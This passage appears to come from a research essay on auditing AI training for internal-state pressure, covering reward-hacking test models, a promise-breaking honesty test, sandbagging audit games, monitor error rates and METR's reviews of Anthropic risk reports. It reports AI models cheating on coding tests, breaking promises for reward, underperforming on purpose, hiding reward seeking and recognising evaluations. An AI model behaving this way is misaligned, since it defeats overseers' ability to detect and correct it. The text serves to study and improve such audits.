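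They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Averaged over three opposing parties, the gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had learned less reward hacking.

In a test of honesty, a model promised its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.75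 to 4.2 in log-odds.

That comparison needed two checkpoints. With only the finished model, the auditor has a single gap and must judge whether it is unusual, which is hard because the original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points without any deliberate training to cheat. A gap near zero is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and the copies didn't always recall the documents while doing a task. Fine-tuning may also have changed the copies in other ways, and a more capable model might recognise the implanted belief and hide its reaction.

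The method could perhaps be adapted to internal-state signals. The documents might say that the grader marks down any doubt in the model's reasoning, while users want to see that doubt. If the copy that learned this voiced fewer doubts than a copy taught the opposite, its reasoning would depend on what it thinks is rewarded. The result still wouldn't show that a grader had ever read the reasoning in training.

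Such a test would also miss the pressure from a gradient that flows directly through a probe. That gradient can change the model's activations without teaching the model anything about a grader, so there would be no belief for the documents to reverse.

### Testing the audit method

Before anyone relies on a method for detecting internal-state pressure, researchers should test it on models whose training history they know. They could train copies of one base model, some with a confidence reward, some with a probe penalty and some with a grader that reads the reasoning. Other copies would get the same data and amount of training without any of these signals.

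The test also needs models that show the same symptom for a different reason, such as a model that became overconfident by imitating confident transcripts. Otherwise, an auditor who can only detect overconfidence will get credit for detecting the reward that caused it. Someone outside the auditing team should hold the answer key, and the auditors should commit to a probability for each model before they see the key.

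Taylor and colleagues offer a good template for the rules. A model counted as a sandbagger if a secret password in its prompt raised its score on some test by at least ten percentage points, which proved that it had been underperforming. Innocent models could score no more than five points below the model they came from on any test. To win outright, the auditors had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every innocent model, and give evidence that a referee could follow. For internal-state pressure, the builders would have to show that the signal entered training and, separately, whether it did any harm.

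How researchers build their test models can affect the results as much as the tool they are testing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found large differences in how well interpretability tools worked on models trained in different ways to have the same quirk, even after allowing for how strongly each model showed it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reanalysed 19 of those models. A tool that translates intermediate activations into words recovered the quirk better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Two of the models each showed their quirk 71% of the time, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation, so a tool that fails on it might still work well on a healthy model.

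They recommend checking test models for such damage and suggest averaging a trained model's weights with the original's to undo some of it. Even then, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviours will also find those that arise naturally.

Good results on small tests can be luck. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty, so the perfect score against overt saboteurs doesn't rule out a poor method. If auditors caught 18 of 20 affected models, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 68% to 99%. They would need a similar number of unaffected models to estimate the false alarm rate.

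### How many alarms would be true?

Suppose a method catches 90% of affected models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and that 5% of all models are affected. Of 1,000 models, 50 are affected and the method flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 unaffected models. The chance that a flagged model is really affected is

$$\frac{0.90\times0.05}{0.90\times0.05+0.10\times0.95}=\frac{45}{140}\approx0.32$$

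So only about a third of the alarms are true, even though the method sounds accurate. A clean result is more reliable here, since only 5 of the 860 models that pass (0.6%) are affected.

If other evidence, such as a developer's published description of its methods, had already put the chance at 50%, an alarm would raise it to 90%. A second alarm, from a test with the same error rates, would raise the original 32% to 81%, provided that the two tests' errors were independent. Two probes that both break under ordinary fine-tuning would not meet that condition.

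The 90% and 10% are made up. Nobody can measure the real rates yet, because no public auditing test set appears to contain models trained on internal-state signals. AuditBench trained its models on conversations and documents. The sandbagging models learned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the model from the Marks game, but that model's rewards concerned its written responses. As earlier sections described, researchers have trained models against probes and on the models' own confidence, so they know how to make the missing test models. They would still need to add matched controls and give the whole set to auditors who don't know which models are the controls.

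## What an audit report can claim

Two reports can describe the same evidence accurately and leave readers with different impressions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was only just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

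An audit of internal-state signals has the same problem with wording. An auditor could describe the same incident as "the grader read the model's reasoning" or "training taught the model to hide its reasoning", but the second claim needs much more evidence.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Evidence needed | Access required | Still possible if every check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
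| A signal entered training | Logged inputs, loss terms or filter rules that contain the signal, with a count of affected rollouts | Training code and logs | The signal had no effect, or other signals also entered |
| It influenced reward | The same rollouts scored with and without the signal | The grader, stored rollouts and reward settings | The influence was too weak to change the model |
| It changed behaviour | Several training runs with and without the signal, compared on labelled tasks | An earlier checkpoint, the training data and enough compute for reruns | The reruns differ from the original run, or the signal also changed something nobody measured |
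| A named monitor still works | Its hit rate and false alarm rate on labelled cases, including the trained model's own rollouts | The monitor, the trained model and trustworthy labels | It misses kinds of misbehaviour that the labels don't cover, or the next update breaks it |
| The model is free of hidden reward seeking | A test that a model hiding its reward seeking could not pass | Unknown, since no such test exists | The model recognised the tests, or nobody tried the situation that matters |

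Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. In the OpenAI incident, graders had certainly read the chains of thought, but nobody could show that this had changed the scores they gave.

Showing that a signal entered training is also much easier than showing that none did, because one logged input is enough. To show that none did, the auditor needs a complete inventory, and even then can only put an upper limit on what a search might have missed. For example, if an auditor reads 3,000 random inputs and finds no leak, about 0.1% of all inputs could still contain one.

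That limit applies only to the records the auditor sampled from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three break-ins to real systems. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out. Anthropic found that set only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

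It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show how many others the search would miss.

### Why no audit can rule out hidden reward seeking

A model that acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards will behave well whenever it thinks a grader is watching and rewards good behaviour. Good test results are therefore likely whether or not the model seeks reward. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this problem about the system card for Claude Opus 4, asking whether a deceptive model wouldn't have produced the same observations. (nostalgebraist doubted that the model really was deceptive, but said that very little of this doubt came from the evidence in the card.)

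The size of the problem depends on how often a hidden reward seeker would pass. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model is one. If a reward seeker passes with probability s and an innocent model with probability c, then after a pass the probability is

$$\Pr(\text{reward seeker}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+c(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose π is 5% and c is 99%. If reward seekers pass only 20% of the time, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 1%. If they pass 90% of the time, it lowers the probability only to 4.6%. To measure s, researchers would need models known to hide reward seeking that arose on its own. They have only models that were deliberately trained to hide something, like the one in the auditing game.

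Looking for signs that the model recognised a test doesn't solve this. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model rarely mentioned spontaneously that a scenario seemed unreal, but nostalgebraist notes that earlier research found strategically deceptive behaviour even when the text contained no such reasoning. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was a similar worry that the model's awareness of being evaluated may have weakened the alignment assessment (METR, 2026).

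Interpretability might eventually help, because a model's activations could differ between two situations even if its behaviour didn't. But an auditor would need a tool that recognises hidden reward seeking without having seen labelled examples of it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms and is moving towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has found it easier to translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that do this. However, the team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

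An auditor can reasonably use a tool based on internal-state signals to find leads, then check them against behaviour or training records. If the tool finds nothing, the auditor should report the tool's hit rate on known cases rather than describe the model as clean. The auditor should also report whether the developer used the tool to choose training data or checkpoints, since a production monitor can easily end up being used for that too.

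An auditor can still make narrower claims. For example, an auditor who has taught copies of a model opposite beliefs about a grader can report how much the copies' behaviour differed on the tasks tested. That doesn't rule out reward seeking elsewhere, but another auditor can repeat the measurement.

### Three ways to treat withheld information

Developers often summarise evidence without publishing it. The OpenAI incident led Redwood Research to distinguish three ways a reader can respond:

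- Assume the best: the missing information probably supports the developer's conclusion.
- Count only what is shown: draw a conclusion from the published evidence and give no weight to assurances without support.
- Assume the worst: suppose that the developer chose what to publish in order to persuade.

Suppose an auditor requires a monitor to catch at least 80% of planted hacks. The developer reports that the monitor caught 45 of 50, but withholds the results for another 50. The hit rate is 95% if the auditor assumes the monitor caught all of the other 50, 90% if the auditor counts only the published results, and 45% if the auditor assumes it missed all of the others. The monitor passes in the first two cases and fails in the third, so the verdict depends on how the auditor treats the withheld results.

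Redwood's verdict on OpenAI's post varied in the same way. Redwood found the post very reasonable when assuming the best, and somewhat weaker when counting only what was shown, because in several places OpenAI staff said that something was fine without sharing the evidence. When Redwood assumed the worst, it found the post "absolutely not convincing". Its main assessment was closest to the second of these. Redwood also reports that missing information had made its first draft hard to write, and that OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

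Withholding information doesn't prove bad faith. Redwood considered the scale of the reinforcement learning to be the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post, and it was left out because it is commercially sensitive. But without it, readers still can't calculate how many rollouts were affected.

An auditor can say which conclusions hold under the worst assumption about the missing material, and name the missing item that could overturn each of the others. This is more useful than applying one assumption to the whole report. If the auditor has seen the withheld material, a statement about it can narrow the range of what readers need to consider. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it says so. A reader who trusts METR then has little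 reason to assume the worst about the gaps.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The rating applied to its models as of 15 July. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

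These judgements are compatible because risk can be low for several reasons. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is misaligned, able to do great damage, and not stopped by safeguards. With made-up figures of 30% for misalignment, 1% for sufficient ability and 50% for safeguards failing, each probability depending on the ones before it, the overall chance is

$$0.30\times0.01\times0.50=0.0015$$

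or 0.15%. The result is small because of the 1%, even though the figures for alignment and safeguards are poor. METR's agreement rested mainly on ability in this way. It thought the models' limited capabilities were a better reason for confidence than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

Such a conclusion can quickly become outdated. If the 1% rises to 50%, the overall chance becomes 7.5%, even if alignment and monitoring stay the same. METR later studied AI research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. A claim based on limited capability therefore needs a date and a model name, and it needs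 retesting for each new model.

Capability test results also depend partly on alignment, because a model might deliberately do badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model may have stronger hidden capabilities and more awareness of evaluations than the company believes.

The structure of Anthropic's argument shows why it is hard to be confident about misalignment itself. Anthropic calls unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, none stronger than "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes used, and the alignment assessment.

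Independent evidence can add up. If the starting probability were 20% and each of four independent lines of evidence cut the odds to a third of their previous value, the result would be about 0.3%. But if all four depended on the same assumption, they might together justify only one such cut, which would leave almost 8%. The evidence here overlaps somewhat, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic's assessments would have caught misalignment in them.

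METR had distinguished between a conclusion and the argument for it before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. An auditor can word a finding about an internal-state signal the same way: "The monitor probably still works, but the developer's tests don't establish it."

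The October review also shows that withheld evidence can change an assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A public reader would have overrated the monitoring by assuming the best about the missing evidence or by counting only what was shown. Assuming the worst would have been more accurate on this point, although METR still judged the overall risk to be low.

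Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could therefore see what Anthropic had left out of the public version, but not what it might have left out of the internal one.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none of those changes altered a conclusion. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced different terms for future work. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, in a role Anthropic compares to that of resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and workspace.

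OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessors | Access | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, for the October misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto |
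| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's team | Evaluators have more limited rights to publish |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

A developer with no veto over an auditor's conclusions can still keep the evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from over eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

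Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. She says companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove, so the urgent task is to produce better evidence. Public evidence lets other companies try to replicate a method, scientists outside the industry reach their own conclusions, and readers tell a thorough assessor from a friendly one.

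Anthropic says some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and cites details of computing power and training as examples. Much of what an audit of internal-state signals needs to report is commercially sensitive in this sense. Reporting ratios may be a workable compromise. A developer could let an auditor publish the share of rollouts affected and the change in reward in standard deviations, while keeping the size of the run secret. Readers would still not know the total number of affected rollouts, which Redwood needed to judge whether a weak signal could matter.

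Access to a model also doesn't include access to its training. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4, which let them study behaviour but not trace a reward. Apollo Research has called for third-party assessments of training runs, which would come closer to what the first three claims in the table require.

The auditor's independence also matters. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its study of AI research at Anthropic, though it used free tokens. If Goodfire's work at OpenAI covers training through probes, the report should disclose that Goodfire develops such methods commercially.

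### A model finding

In this invented case, a developer discovers that one of its graders may have read the hidden reasoning of a coding model, Model K, and asks an auditor to investigate.

> A grader read Model K's reasoning during training, and this slightly lowered some rewards. The auditor examined the second of three reinforcement-learning stages, which used 2 million rollouts from 40 environments. The developer supplied the training code, the grader's logged inputs and the final model, but withheld the reward code for the third stage. The auditor searched every logged input for passages copied from the reasoning and found them in three environments, which produced 60,000 rollouts (3%). The grader then rescored 5,000 of these rollouts with and without the reasoning. Seeing it lowered the score by 0.004 on average (95% interval: 0.001 to 0.007), or 1% of the standard deviation of reward.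 The auditor also read 3,000 random inputs from the other 37 environments and found no reasoning, but the grader could still have received a summary of it in up to 0.1% of inputs there, or about 1,900 rollouts. Finally, the auditor ran the developer's hacking probe on 1,000 rollouts from the final model. The probe flagged 170 of the 200 rollouts that hidden tests had identified as hacks (85%) and 16 of the other 800 (2%). Its true hit rate on hacks of this kind could be anywhere from 79% to 90%. The auditor did not rerun the training, so it does not claim that the exposure changed the model's behaviour. It also did not test the probe on hacks that the hidden tests miss, or look for reward seeking that leads to no hack.

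A reader who assumes the worst about the third stage can still accept that the grader read the reasoning and that doing so changed its scores, because the auditor measured both from second-stage records. The probe result is less secure because, if the developer trained against the probe in the third stage, the model may have learned hacks that both the probe and the hidden tests miss, and the 85% figure would not apply to those.
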